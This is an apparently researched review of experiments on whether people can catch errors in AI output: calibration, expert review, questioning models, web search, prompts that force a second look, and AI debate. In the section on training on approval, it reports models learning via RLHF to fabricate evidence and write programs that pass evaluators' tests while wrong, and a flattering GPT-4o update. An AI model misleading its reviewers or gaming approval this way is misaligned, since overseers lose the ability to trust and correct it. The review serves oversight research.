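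A person can be well calibrated without being able to tell right answers from wrong ones. GPT-3.5 got 55% of its questions right, so someone who put the chance at 55% every time would be perfectly calibrated but would have no idea which answers to reject.

People did worse than the models on both measures. They generally overestimated how often the AI was right, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

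People may overestimate the AI less in ordinary use. The researchers chose questions to make the model's confidence range evenly from low to high, so it got many more wrong than it would in a typical set. People who judged the AI by their everyday experience would therefore have expected too much. The harder questions don't explain the discrimination gap, because people still had both right and wrong answers to tell apart.

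Both gaps narrowed when the researchers made the explanations open with doubtful language if the model's confidence was low and firm language if it was high. The models' confidence therefore contained some useful information about their errors that was missing from their usual explanations. This remedy can only work for errors made with low confidence. If an AI wrongly rates a liability clause as sound with high confidence, its explanation will use firm language too.

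### What people go by

People who can't judge the content of an answer have to rely on other cues. Steyvers and colleagues found that length is one, but it doesn't explain the other results. In the legal study, the AI's advice was shorter than the lawyers', averaging 124 words to their 170, and harder to read, according to a standard formula based on word and sentence length. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that people may have taken complexity as a sign of quality.

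In the medical study, by contrast, the doctors' and the AI's answers were similar in length and reading difficulty, but people felt they understood the AI's answers better. Some of the doctors seem to have typed in a hurry. One doctor's answer about taping an athlete's fingers has several misspellings and a hard-to-follow sentence, while the AI's answer to the same question is tidy. People may have used something like polish as their cue, although neither study tested this directly.

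Polished writing is a reasonable sign of accuracy in human writers, because someone who takes care over spelling may also take care over facts, but this doesn't hold for an AI.

References can mislead in the same way. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three academics in communication and technology judged answers from four chatbots in three rounds. They tended to give higher marks to dense answers and answers with many references, whether or not the references were reliable or relevant. The study is useful mainly for its examples, since it is very small and the evaluators belonged to the research team, so it can't show how common this is.

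One question asked about changes in a new UNESCO charter on AI education, which does not exist. Google's Gemini correctly answered that there was no such charter, but then listed changes anyway, based on other UNESCO documents. None of the three evaluators reported this contradiction. When another question asked about an invented summit in Brussels, Gemini described its outcomes and cited respectable sources on related topics. None of these sources mentioned the summit, but a reader who only counted them would have been reassured.

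The evaluators also disagreed with one another. For the relevance of an answer about which train or bus to catch for a meeting, one gave the lowest mark, one the middle and one the highest. All three had instructions and marking criteria, but they seem to have judged each answer as a whole and then filled in the separate marks to match.

### Training an AI on people's approval

Developers use human ratings to train AI as well as to test it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the AI learns to produce answers that this model scores highly. If people reward polish and miss errors, the AI may learn to produce answers that are more polished but contain more errors.

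In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write computer programs, using rewards meant to stand in for human approval. People then had three to ten minutes to judge whether each answer or program was correct.

After the training, people approved the models' work more often, but the work was no more accurate. They accepted more of the wrong answers, so their catch rate fell by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 points for the programs, though they were no less skilled than before.

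The errors had become harder to see. On the reading questions, models picked out or made up evidence for a wrong answer and argued for it more consistently. Their programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for. Some passed every test the evaluators thought to run but failed others.

These were small models by today's standards, and the evaluators had little time. People with time to read the whole passage would presumably have caught more, but few reviewers at work have unlimited time. The experiment also doesn't depend on anyone intending to deceive, since the models learned whatever earned the reward.

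A case outside the laboratory came in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model flatter users. The company said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. In trials before the release, users had liked the new version, but some of the company's expert testers had said it felt slightly off, and OpenAI went with the users. The problem was more one of manner than of factual error, but here too training had increased people's approval without improving the answers.

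These results are a problem for the manager, because catch rates measured with one AI may not hold for the next. If a firm finds that its managers catch 40% of the bad clauses in this year's drafts, and the developer then trains the AI to get approval from people like them, that rate could fall even as the drafts look better.

### Clever people outside their field

Most of these experiments tested ordinary members of the public. A firm might hope that highly educated people would do better, even outside their own subject.

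David Rein and colleagues provided some of the best evidence on this in *GPQA: A Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A Benchmark* (2023). They asked people who had, or were studying for, doctorates in biology, physics and chemistry to write difficult multiple-choice questions with four options. Other experts in the same field and skilled people from other fields then tried to answer them. The outsiders could search the web freely but not use AI assistants, and they spent more than half an hour per question on average.

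The experts answered 65% correctly, or 74% if we leave out clear mistakes that they recognised afterwards. The outsiders answered 34% correctly, when guessing would have given 25%. If people either know an answer or guess at random, the experts knew about 53% of the answers and the outsiders about 12%:

share known = (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75

The outsiders' general intelligence, scientific training, time and web access made up for only a small part of the knowledge they lacked. They knew how to find and read scientific papers, but the question writers had deliberately made the answers hard to find by searching. The writers also earned bonuses when experts succeeded and outsiders failed, so the gap between the two groups is wider than it would be for a typical question in these sciences.

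The non-experts in GPQA also had to find the answers themselves. They had no proposed answer or explanation to check, though this also meant that no explanation could mislead them.

In 2023, the strongest system tested, based on GPT-4, scored 39%. By late 2025, leading models were scoring above 90% on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 better-checked questions. Rein and colleagues wanted questions that people could use to practise supervising an AI that knew more than they did, and leading models now do better on them than the experts did.

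### When experts do the checking

GPQA gave experts short questions, each with a single right answer. AI now also writes long research reports that draw on dozens of sources. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested how well specialists could check such reports.

The researchers recruited doctoral students in fields such as public health, control theory and environmental engineering. Each student proposed six research questions on topics where they had published. AI systems wrote a report on each question, and the student chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking, then judged 40 claims in each. Some of these were hidden test claims to which the researchers already knew the answer, and the students knew they had to pass such tests to be paid in full.

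The researchers planted an error in 120 of the 143 test claims, and the other 23 were true. Some flawed claims cited papers that don't exist. Others reversed cause and effect, or dropped a qualification so that a finding about one group seemed to apply to everyone.

Working alone, the specialists judged only 87 of the 143 test claims correctly (60.8%). Because 120 of the claims were false, someone who rejected every claim unread would have scored 84%, though the specialists had no way of knowing that most were false. They caught between 64 (53%) and 87 (about 73%) of the 120 errors, depending on how many of the 23 true claims they judged correctly. The catch rate is probably nearer the lower figure, since specialists are unlikely to have rejected every true claim.

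This was close to the best case for human review, since the reviewers were motivated specialists who had picked the reports themselves. They still missed at least a quarter of the errors. When the researchers later showed them the test claims and explained how each was made, the specialists agreed with the intended verdict 99.3% of the time, so they had the knowledge to recognise the errors they had missed. Their accuracy also rose to 90.9% after they reviewed AI checkers' verdicts.

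Huang and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to the amount of work. A report can contain hundreds of claims, and a hard claim can take hours to check because the evidence is scattered across technical papers. In a pilot study, reviewers' attention faded noticeably over long sessions. The main study therefore sampled the riskier claims, but still asked each specialist to judge 120.

Experts can also overlook errors that are easy to check. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, watched ten NASA scientists and engineers with 10 to 45 years of experience judge an AI's answers to questions about their own papers. The AI was Mixtral, a fairly small model that made many mistakes.

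The scientists were good at finding errors of substance. All ten noticed misinterpretations of a paper in the AI's answers, and eight noticed that an answer had missed a paper's main point. One asked what a diffractive optic was, and the AI answered that it works by processes such as reflection, refraction and absorption. The scientist saw at once that the list left out diffraction, the principle such a device works by. Another asked about the benefits of a safety system in normal operation. The system only operates in a crash, and the scientist noticed that the AI had wrongly treated a crash as normal operation.

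But only one of the ten scientists checked unprompted whether the citations were correct. Another noticed a false one by chance, because it had the scientist's own name wrong. When the researchers gave them a list of specific errors to look for, at least five found invented details in citations that they had missed before.

Checking whether a paper has the stated authors and page numbers takes no knowledge of aeronautics, and a professional fact-checker would probably have done it first. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that the scientists didn't know that AI often makes up citations, and that checking them was tedious in a two-hour session. The study included only ten people and one weak model, so we can't say how often experts in general skip this check. But the result fits the definition of critical thinking as both a skill and a habit, since these scientists certainly had the skill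 but skipped the check.

### How large the expert advantage is

Experts have the largest advantage over lay people when an error conflicts with something only an expert would know, as with the diffractive optic. GPQA provides the clearest measure of this advantage, with experts scoring 65% and non-experts 34%. The studies of research reports and NASA papers had no lay group, so they show that experts miss a lot but not how much more lay people would have missed. The medical study used physicians' ratings as the standard, so it didn't measure how often the physicians were wrong.

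An expert's advantage over an outsider in oversight also depends on how good the AI is. Suppose that, on the same four-option questions, an AI is right 90% of the time, an expert 65% and an outsider 34%. Suppose also that all their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options.

| | Expert | Outsider |
|---|---|---|
| How often the reviewer disagrees with the AI | 40% | 67% |
| Chance that the AI is wrong when they disagree | 22% | 12% |
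| Chance that the reviewer is right when they disagree | 16% | 5% |

Neither the expert nor the outsider should overrule the AI. But when the expert disagrees with it, the chance that the AI is wrong rises from 10% to 22%, so the answer is worth checking again. When the outsider disagrees, the chance rises only to 12%. A firm that sent every answer the outsider disagreed with to a second expert would send two-thirds of all answers, and these would be only slightly more likely to be wrong than answers picked at random.

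People and AI often find the same questions hard, so even the expert's disagreement would be less informative than the table suggests. An expert who knows which of their own answers are reliable could do better by objecting only when the AI contradicts one of those.

Expertise also seems to be narrower than job titles suggest. In their pilot study, Huang and colleagues asked specialists in one way of improving language models to check reports about another. The reviewers were slower and made more errors, though outsiders would regard both topics as the same field. Second reviewers from slightly different specialities often deferred to the first, so their agreement added little. Huang and colleagues published no figures for these observations, but they are what one would expect if experts rely on patterns remembered from the particular material they work with.

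Experts can agree fairly well when they have written standards to apply. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the evaluation company Forum AI, reports how well pairs of experts agreed when they judged AI answers about the news. It uses Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The experts reached 0.72 on whether answers were neutral, and 0.69 and 0.83 on two measures of source quality. An alpha of 0.72 means they still disagreed 28% as much as they would have by chance. Two experts can also agree because they both missed the same error.

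A firm that replaces the sales manager with a lawyer should therefore expect a real improvement, but not a reliable one. The improvement depends on whether the lawyer works on this kind of contract, how many clauses the lawyer has to read in an afternoon, and whether the lawyer looks up the cases the AI cites.

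## Whether questioning the AI or searching the web helps non-experts

A manager without a law degree who doubts a clause can ask the AI to explain its reasoning, look up the law online, or work through questions designed to make them reconsider. If these methods let non-experts catch most of the errors, critical thinking might be enough for oversight, at least with the right procedure.

### The sandwiching design

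This is awkward to test because someone has to know the right answers, but the people checking the AI's work must not. In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a design called sandwiching, which uses a model whose knowledge falls between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model by any method except consulting experts or anything experts have written. At the end, the experts judge whether the non-experts succeeded.

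For example, people with no medical training might try to make a model give only sound medical advice. They could ask it the same question in many ways and accept only the advice it repeats. Doctors would then grade the results. If a method kept passing this test on the first attempt, people would have some reason to trust the method with an AI so capable that no expert could check its work.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version. People chatted with a model about four-option questions whose answers were already known, so no experts had to take part. Some were exam questions from many subjects. Others were about stories of roughly 5,000 words, and people had only five minutes per question, which isn't enough time to read the story.

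| | Exam questions | Timed reading questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 66% | 67% |
| People chatting with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts, or readers with no time limit (earlier estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People using the model did clearly better than either people or the model alone. On the exam questions, they said they asked for facts and definitions before asking for an answer. They also asked about each option separately, clearing the chat in between so that the model could not just stay consistent with its last reply. They said they learned to trust its facts more than its arithmetic. On the reading questions, they asked for a quotation that contained the answer and then looked for it in the story.

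Participants' confidence also rose, and the increase was mostly justified. On the exam questions, confidence rose from 54% to 80% and accuracy from 57% to 75%. But when their pooled answer had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. Some participants had accepted the model's confident false claims because they knew too little about the subject to object.

These figures come from eight people. Five people answered each kind of question, but Bowman and colleagues excluded one from each group for scoring too high without help (84% and 89%). Excluding them was justified because the study needed people who know less than the model, but it also removed the people the model was least likely to help. Participants saw the right answer after each question, which an overseer of a truly superior AI could not do. This probably taught them little, since scores rose by less than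 one point between the first and second halves of the work.

### What the participants already knew

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, went back to the data from this experiment and found that participants sent more messages on exam questions they ended up getting wrong (5.6 on average) than on those they got right (4.5). In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 5.8 and 3.6. The participants knew some of the exam material, and Recchia and colleagues suggest that they may have answered a question themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's answer.

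The message counts don't prove this. People ask more about hard questions, and would probably have got more of those wrong however good their questioning was. But a rough calculation shows that the simple strategy could have produced the whole gain. If people either know an answer or guess among four options, a score of 57.2% means they know about 42.9% of the answers. Suppose they give those answers themselves and accept the model's answer to everything else, where it is right 57.2% of the time:

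0.429 + 0.571 × 0.572 = 0.756

The participants' actual score was 75.4%. The calculation assumes that people can tell what they know, and that the model does equally well on the questions they know and the ones they don't. The strategy would gain less if people and the model find the same questions easy, and more with the best prompting, so the close match is partly luck. Still, the calculation comes close to the actual score without assuming that anyone detects errors by questioning the model.

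The same calculation for the reading questions gives 72%, and the participants scored 77%. Here they could check the model's quotations against the story, so some of their gain may have come from checking, although better prompting of the model could also explain it.

Which explanation is right matters to an overseer, because skill at questioning might still work on a better AI, while the advantage of having knowledge the AI lacks will shrink as the AI gains that knowledge. The sales manager never had that advantage in contract law.

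### Questioning a chatbot about law, surgery and Lojban

Recchia and colleagues therefore chose subjects that few people know anything about: contract law, the law of evidence, surgery, and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. In their first study, 192 people each answered one two-option question from each subject. The researchers picked the questions so that the model, GPT-3.5, got exactly three of each person's four right when asked directly.

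Before starting, participants learned the techniques that had seemed to work in the earlier experiment, such as asking for specific facts and clearing the chat to expose contradictions. They knew the model was usually but not always right, and they couldn't use the web. For each question, they gave the probability they assigned to each option, questioned the model for as long as they liked, and then gave new probabilities. This typically involved about seven minutes of questioning.

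Non-experts working alone got 55% of the questions right, slightly better than guessing. After questioning the model, they got 71% right. The model itself got 75% right, so the non-experts would have done better by accepting its answers.

Participants chose the right option in 72 of the 192 cases (37.5%) where the model's direct answer was wrong. Their overall score implies that they also rejected about 18% of its right answers. They were therefore about 2.1 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to reject a right one. To improve on an AI that is right 75% of the time, a reviewer needs that ratio to be above 3. Reviewers like these would help only if the AI was right less than about two-thirds of the time.

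Even the 37.5% overstates how much questioning helped. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model happened to give the right answer during the chat. In another 12, participants had learned nothing useful, pressed the wrong option, already knew the answer or cheated. That leaves 40 cases, or 21% of the model's errors, in which participants used critical thinking, either catching the model contradicting itself or piecing the answer together from its replies.

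Clearing the chat and asking again also exposes an error only if the model contradicts itself. If an AI has learned a rule of contract law wrongly, it may apply the wrong rule in every chat the manager starts. Recchia and colleagues add that an AI trying to deceive people could keep its answers consistent.

Questioning the AI made people somewhat better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but it also made them more confident in the wrong ones. Someone who started out 50% sure of the model's answer would typically have ended up about 82% sure if it was right and 69% sure if it was wrong.

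The researchers then had GPT-3.5 imitate each participant's way of questioning on 72 new questions. When it imitated the most successful participant, its accuracy rose from 75% to 85%. This participant's long exchanges made the model reconsider its first answer, so the improvement may have come mostly from having the model work through more steps. Newer models often work through such steps before they answer, without being prompted.

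### Whether better reasoners did better

The first study also tested participants' general reasoning, which makes it one of the few direct tests of whether critical thinkers oversee AI better. Accuracy on the main task had a correlation of 0.25 with numeracy, which accounts for about 6% of the variation in people's scores, and 0.15 with syllogistic reasoning (judging whether a conclusion follows from its premises), which accounts for about 2%. Scores on a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose puzzles have a tempting wrong answer that people reject only if they stop to think, had no significant link with accuracy. Neither numeracy nor syllogistic reasoning predicted success in Recchia and colleagues' regression models.

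The true link could be stronger than this. Each person answered only four questions, so luck had a large effect on their scores, which makes any real relationship look weaker. For example, someone with a 71% chance of getting each question right would get two or fewer right about a third of the time.

It's also unclear how the better reasoners got higher scores. A participant could score well by catching the model's one error or by leaving its three right answers alone. Numerate people may simply have understood that overruling a source that is right 75% of the time is usually a mistake. That would make them better at deferring, which is useful, but the firm could get the same result by signing every draft without reading it.

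### Reading the case for both answers

Before the chat, half the participants read two arguments that the model had written, one for each option. The model's preferred answer swayed these participants less. Starting from 50%, they would have ended up about 74% sure of it, compared with 83% for the other participants. They also chose the right option more often when the model was wrong.

This is the clearest improvement in error detection in either of Recchia's studies, but it came from an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance. Overall accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The probabilities people gave were less accurate with the arguments, and Brier scores were about 14% higher (higher is worse). People who hadn't read the arguments tended to be confident in the model, which was right three times in four, so their confidence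 was usually justified.

The arguments may still be useful when missing an error is much worse than raising a false alarm. Reading two prepared arguments is also a very short form of debate, and a longer debate might help more.

### Twenty minutes of research

The second study, by Recchia and colleagues, gave people more time and let them search the web. It recruited 106 freelancers in Britain, who each worked through 48 two-option questions on the same subjects over several weeks. For each question, they read an answer and explanation from the June 2023 version of GPT-4, then researched it online for about 20 minutes. They couldn't use AI in their research. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time.

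Half of them also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to check its answer. One question asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The two options differed in one verb, and the list included both verbs.

People with the list got 73% right, and those without it got 74%. In the first group of recruits, those with the list did slightly worse. In the second, who earned an extra $15 for each right answer, the list made no difference. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions on the lists would point a non-expert in a useful direction, which is a problem for any plan to have an AI tell people how to check it.

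At 20 minutes each, 48 questions take 16 hours, yet neither group did better than someone who accepted every answer immediately.

Doing research made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones, despite a bonus for accuracy. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. An explanation can contain several true statements and still reach the wrong conclusion, and someone who confirms those statements will feel that they have checked the whole explanation. The sales manager might read online that courts generally uphold liability caps between businesses and become more confident in the clause, even though this cap covers deliberate wrongdoing.

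Ten more people answered the same questions using only the web, without seeing GPT-4's answers. They got 73% right on average, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main study, and two scored 50% and 58%. Seeing GPT-4's answers may have moved people's scores closer to GPT-4's own score of 75%, helping weak researchers and holding back strong ones. This is a guess, because the web-only group had just ten people and was not part of the random assignment.

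It may be better for people to do their research before they see the AI's answer, so that a lawyer can check the questions on which they and the AI disagree. Suppose a researcher is right 73% of the time, the AI is right 75% of the time, and their errors are independent. On two-option questions, the lawyer would then check about 38% of the answers and find 73% of the AI's errors. The real share of errors found would be lower, because some questions are hard for both the researcher and the AI. Bowman and colleagues cite research by Gagan Bansal and others that also supports this order. It found that people and AI do worse together when the AI shows its answer and reasons first. But the method works best for questions with a few possible answers. To use it on a contract, a manager would have to write a liability clause before reading the AI's.

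All the models in these experiments are now old. Newer ones get many more such questions right, so it is harder for people to do better than they would by simply accepting the answers. But many newer models can also search the web and link to their sources, which gives people more to check than GPT-3.5 did. The experiments also used only multiple-choice questions on a few subjects, so they are weak evidence of how well people would do with a whole contract or report.

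### When searching makes people believe false things

Research on news also suggests that searching can mislead people. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which Americans judged whether recent news articles were true, some of them after searching online. A panel of professional fact-checkers supplied the correct verdicts.

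In all five experiments, searching made people more likely to believe false or misleading articles, by about 6 to 11 percentage points. In one experiment, people judged an article, searched, and then judged it again. Of those who had correctly called a false article false, 17.6% changed their minds and called it true. Only 5.8% of those who had been wrong switched the other way. Waiting three to six months to search, by which time fact-checks might have appeared, made little difference.

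Searching also made people more likely to believe true articles. In the fifth experiment, belief in true articles rose by 15 points and belief in false ones by 11, so searching made people more willing to believe what they read more than it helped them tell true from false. When people judged the same article twice, belief in true articles rose by only 2 to 5 points, less than belief in false ones.

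The fifth experiment used a browser extension to record what people saw. Aslett and colleagues found that the effect was concentrated among people whose search results included unreliable news sites. Search terms seem to have mattered. When people pasted in a false article's headline or address, 77% of searches returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. One false article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine". Searches with that phrase often led to unreliable sites, while searches for "famine" without "engineered" never did.

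Professional fact-checkers, who read laterally, would have searched for the publisher instead of the headline. But even people who saw only very reliable sites seemed about as likely to believe false articles as people who hadn't searched. This comparison is weaker evidence than the main experiments, because the search terms people chose partly determined which results they saw.

Searching can also help. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people found misleading videos and their speakers less credible after searching the internet. In one experiment that was also about COVID-19, Aslett and colleagues found that searching increased false belief, so the topic alone can't explain the difference.

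A manager might check an AI's contract clause by pasting it into a search engine, which is similar to pasting in a headline. The results will probably be other contracts with the same wording, which show that the clause is common but not that a court would enforce it. Searching for "Can a liability cap cover deliberate wrongdoing?" would be much better, but the manager would have to suspect the problem already to think of that question.

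### Prompts that force a second look

A firm could instead build the questions into the software. A cognitive forcing function is a step in a program that makes users think before they can continue, as a checklist does for pilots. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, which found that such steps reduced people's acceptance of wrong AI advice more than explanations did. People also found the most effective steps frustrating.

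Ghosh and colleagues tested two prompts on 214 people who reviewed an AI's work on five writing tasks, such as summarising product reviews or tidying up council minutes. For each task, people saw the AI's plan and the draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step, or irrelevant steps. One prompt asked people what the AI had assumed in a step of the plan. The other asked which step mattered most and what would happen if it failed. Some people got both prompts and some got neither.

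The assumptions prompt did best in the raw results. People who got it judged the AI's work more accurately, and accepted fewer of the flawed plans, than people who got the "what if" prompt. But they did not do significantly better than people who got no prompt, which is the comparison that matters to a firm deciding whether to add a prompt. People who got both prompts rated them the most helpful but were no more accurate than the other groups, so reviewers' ratings seem to be a poor measure of whether a prompt helps.

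The paper's appendix contradicts the raw results. A statistical model that adjusts for differences between people and tasks estimates accuracy at 33% with the assumptions prompt, 52% with no prompt and 58% with the "what if" prompt. Right and wrong judgments may have been swapped in the model, because it also makes the tasks with errors look easier than the tasks without, while the raw results show they were harder. Subtracting each figure from 100% gives 67%, 48% and 42%, the same order as in the raw results. If the judgments were swapped, the assumptions prompt may be better than the main analysis suggests, but the paper as it stands offers only weak support for it.

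The same uncertainty affects a finding about actively open-minded thinking, which is roughly the willingness to consider evidence against one's own view. According to the appendix, people who scored higher on this trait judged the AI's work less accurately, but if the coding is reversed, they judged it more accurately.

In a separate set of interviews with 12 people, one participant had skimmed a draft and didn't know how to start checking it. The assumptions prompt led this person to return to one step of the plan, where the AI had apparently assumed it had information that wasn't in the source document. The prompt helped because the participant could compare the plan with that document. The same prompt might lead the manager to ask whether a court would enforce the liability clause, but the manager couldn't find the answer in the draft.

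### When people add to what the AI can do

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments on people working with AI, published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The shortfall was clearest in decisions, such as choosing between possible answers, and they did better at creating things, such as text.

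When people were better than the AI at a task, the combination tended to beat both, but when the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the results worse. Recchia and colleagues point out that the average loss disappears if one counts only the experiments from 2022 and 2023, so its size may not apply to current systems. But in their own studies the AI was better than the participants, and adding a person reduced accuracy in the first study.

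People might do better with practice. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), which discusses the same body of experiments, argues that researchers should test how people learn from working with AI, including through feedback. People in the exam experiment hardly improved despite getting feedback, but questions on unrelated topics offer little to learn from. A manager who reviewed similar clauses every week and heard from a lawyer which ones were bad would have a better chance, but would also be learning some contract law.

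The sales manager already has more information than the AI about some parts of the contract. The AI may not have been told that the customer agreed over lunch to a cap of twelve months' fees, or that the firm can't deliver the software by March. The manager is the expert on those points, so their review is likely to improve the draft.

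## Whether a debate between two AIs helps a lay judge

On points of law, where the manager knows less than the AI, a second AI could argue against the first one's draft in a debate. The second AI has a reason to expose lies, but this only helps if the judge recognises them. Experiments can measure how often human judges do.

Many of these experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer. Consultancy is "assigned" when the experimenter picks the answer the AI defends, and "open" when the AI picks it. Which type an experiment uses affects how much the comparison can show.

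### Arguments about a text the judge has not read

The first experiments used human writers in place of AIs. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) asked 194 people two-option questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words and gave them 90 seconds with each story. Some people also saw quotations the writers had picked out, and some saw the quotations with an argument for each answer. The quotations made people more accurate, but the arguments did not improve accuracy further.

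Those arguments did not respond to each other, which might have been the problem. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore added counter-arguments and gave 16 of their best judges up to five minutes. The judges answered 74.8% of questions correctly without any arguments and 72.2% with arguments and counter-arguments, a difference that could be due to chance.

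Debate did better when judges could not see the story. In experiments by Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) and Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024), debaters could read the story and quote from it, while judges relied on what the debaters showed them. Debate beat consultancy in both. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports that Khan's human judges reached up to 88% accuracy.

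However, a hidden text is a narrower problem than a lack of expertise. Someone who hasn't read a story can understand the right paragraph as well as the debaters can once they see it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that debate's advantage weakens when judges can see the text, which suggests that some of the gain came from finding evidence rather than judging it better. The sales manager already has the whole contract, but lacks the training to judge how the law applies to it.

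### Ten topics in science and technology

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested judges who did not know the subject. They recruited about 690 people online and analysed the answers of 507 after exclusions. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that they expected most people to know little about, such as mirror-image molecules, nuclear fusion and exascale supercomputers. For each topic they wrote ten pairs of statements, one true and one false in each pair.

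One pair of statements concerned American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States held back an existing market by banning such flights. The false one was that the government paid for exploratory research and gave up when it concluded that the flights weren't viable.

Participants first said what they believed about the topic in general, for example whether anyone had developed reliable supersonic aircraft. The researchers recruited roughly equal numbers of people with true and false general beliefs. Each person then chose between the two specific statements, read a debate about them, and chose again. They could not look anything up. Both debaters ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and had three turns of up to 100 words. In the consultancy condition, the same model defended one statement, which was true half the time, and participants could ask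 it questions.

| What people did | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then answered a different question on the same topic | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Questioned one AI (assigned consultancy) | 51.25% | 48.75% |
| Read a debate, with a majority vote of three judges | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Read a debate, with a vote of three judges weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

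The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% was statistically significant, as were the gains from voting. The gain on a different question was not.

The 92 people who read a debate started out less accurate than chance, while the 80 people in the consultancy condition started at about 50%. The debate group's low start was unintended. It happened largely because people with a false general belief tended to choose the false statement that matched it. In the debate condition, only 20% of them chose the true one. A low start leaves more errors to correct, so the rise in accuracy may exaggerate how much debate helps.

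The debates seem to have moved people towards the truth. Of the 54 people who were wrong before the debate, 19 (35%) switched to the right answer, while only four of the 38 who were right (11%) switched to the wrong one. If the debates had only made people doubt themselves and guess again, both groups should have switched at about the same rate. That happened with consultancy, where 41% of those who were wrong and 44% of those who were right changed their answers. If half of a group had been right at the start and its members had switched at the same rates as the debate readers, about 62% would have been right at the end.

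Even so, people who had read a debate were wrong 42% of the time. The sample was only 92 people, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 67%, which includes the 50% expected from random guessing.

Carro and colleagues report no direct test of debate against consultancy for human judges. A rough calculation from their figures gives mixed results. If the two methods were equally good, a gap as large as the one between the final scores (57.6% and 48.75%) would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. A gap as large as the one between the changes in score would occur only about 3% of the time, but the debate group's low starting score widens that gap.

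The AIs defending false statements also had a handicap. To keep the two sides from converging, the researchers required each AI to argue from the general belief behind its statement. In the supersonic debate, one AI had to deny that anyone had developed reliable supersonic passenger aircraft, while its opponent pointed to Concorde. An AI defending a bad liability clause would not have this handicap, because it could concede everything true about contract law except the one rule that matters to the clause.

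### Juries and confidence

The 65.3% comes from groups the researchers formed after the experiments, not from real juries. They sorted 216 people into 72 groups of three, so that everyone in a group had read debates about the same statements, and counted each group's votes. The confidence-weighted vote was right in 47 groups, compared with 45 for a simple majority, so the weighting made little difference.

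Most of the benefit of voting is arithmetic. If three people are each right 58% of the time and make independent errors, their majority is right about 62% of the time. A larger jury would be right more often on questions that most members get right, but wrong more often on questions where most members share a misconception.

The accuracy of the weighted vote depended heavily on what the jurors already believed. When most of a group held the true general belief, the vote was right 86% of the time. When most held the false one, it was right 44% of the time, up from 19% before the debate. A firm can't choose jurors with true beliefs about a legal question unless it already knows the answer.

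In another condition, judges discussed the debate in small online groups for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy didn't improve (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it), but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71 out of 100.

Judges' confidence still helped somewhat in deciding which verdicts to trust. When people judged debates alone or before a discussion, 61.3% of their verdicts were right, compared with 75% of those given with a confidence of at least 85. A firm could accept these high-confidence verdicts and send the rest to an expert, but the expert would have to handle about 72% of the questions, and a quarter of the accepted verdicts would be wrong.

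### Judges who already hold strong views

Rahman and colleagues compared debate and consultancy directly. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, and had them judge whether claims about the disease were true. GPT-4o played both the debaters and the consultant, using scientific sources that the researchers supplied, and the judges could ask questions. They ran 448 sessions of each method.

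Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged, at 61.4% before and 60.0% after. The final scores differed significantly.

People with mainstream views gained the most from debate relative to consultancy. Debate raised their accuracy from 64.2% to 71.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 63.4% to about 56%. Sceptics improved with both methods, reaching 69.0% with debate and 64.3% with consultancy, but that difference could be due to chance.

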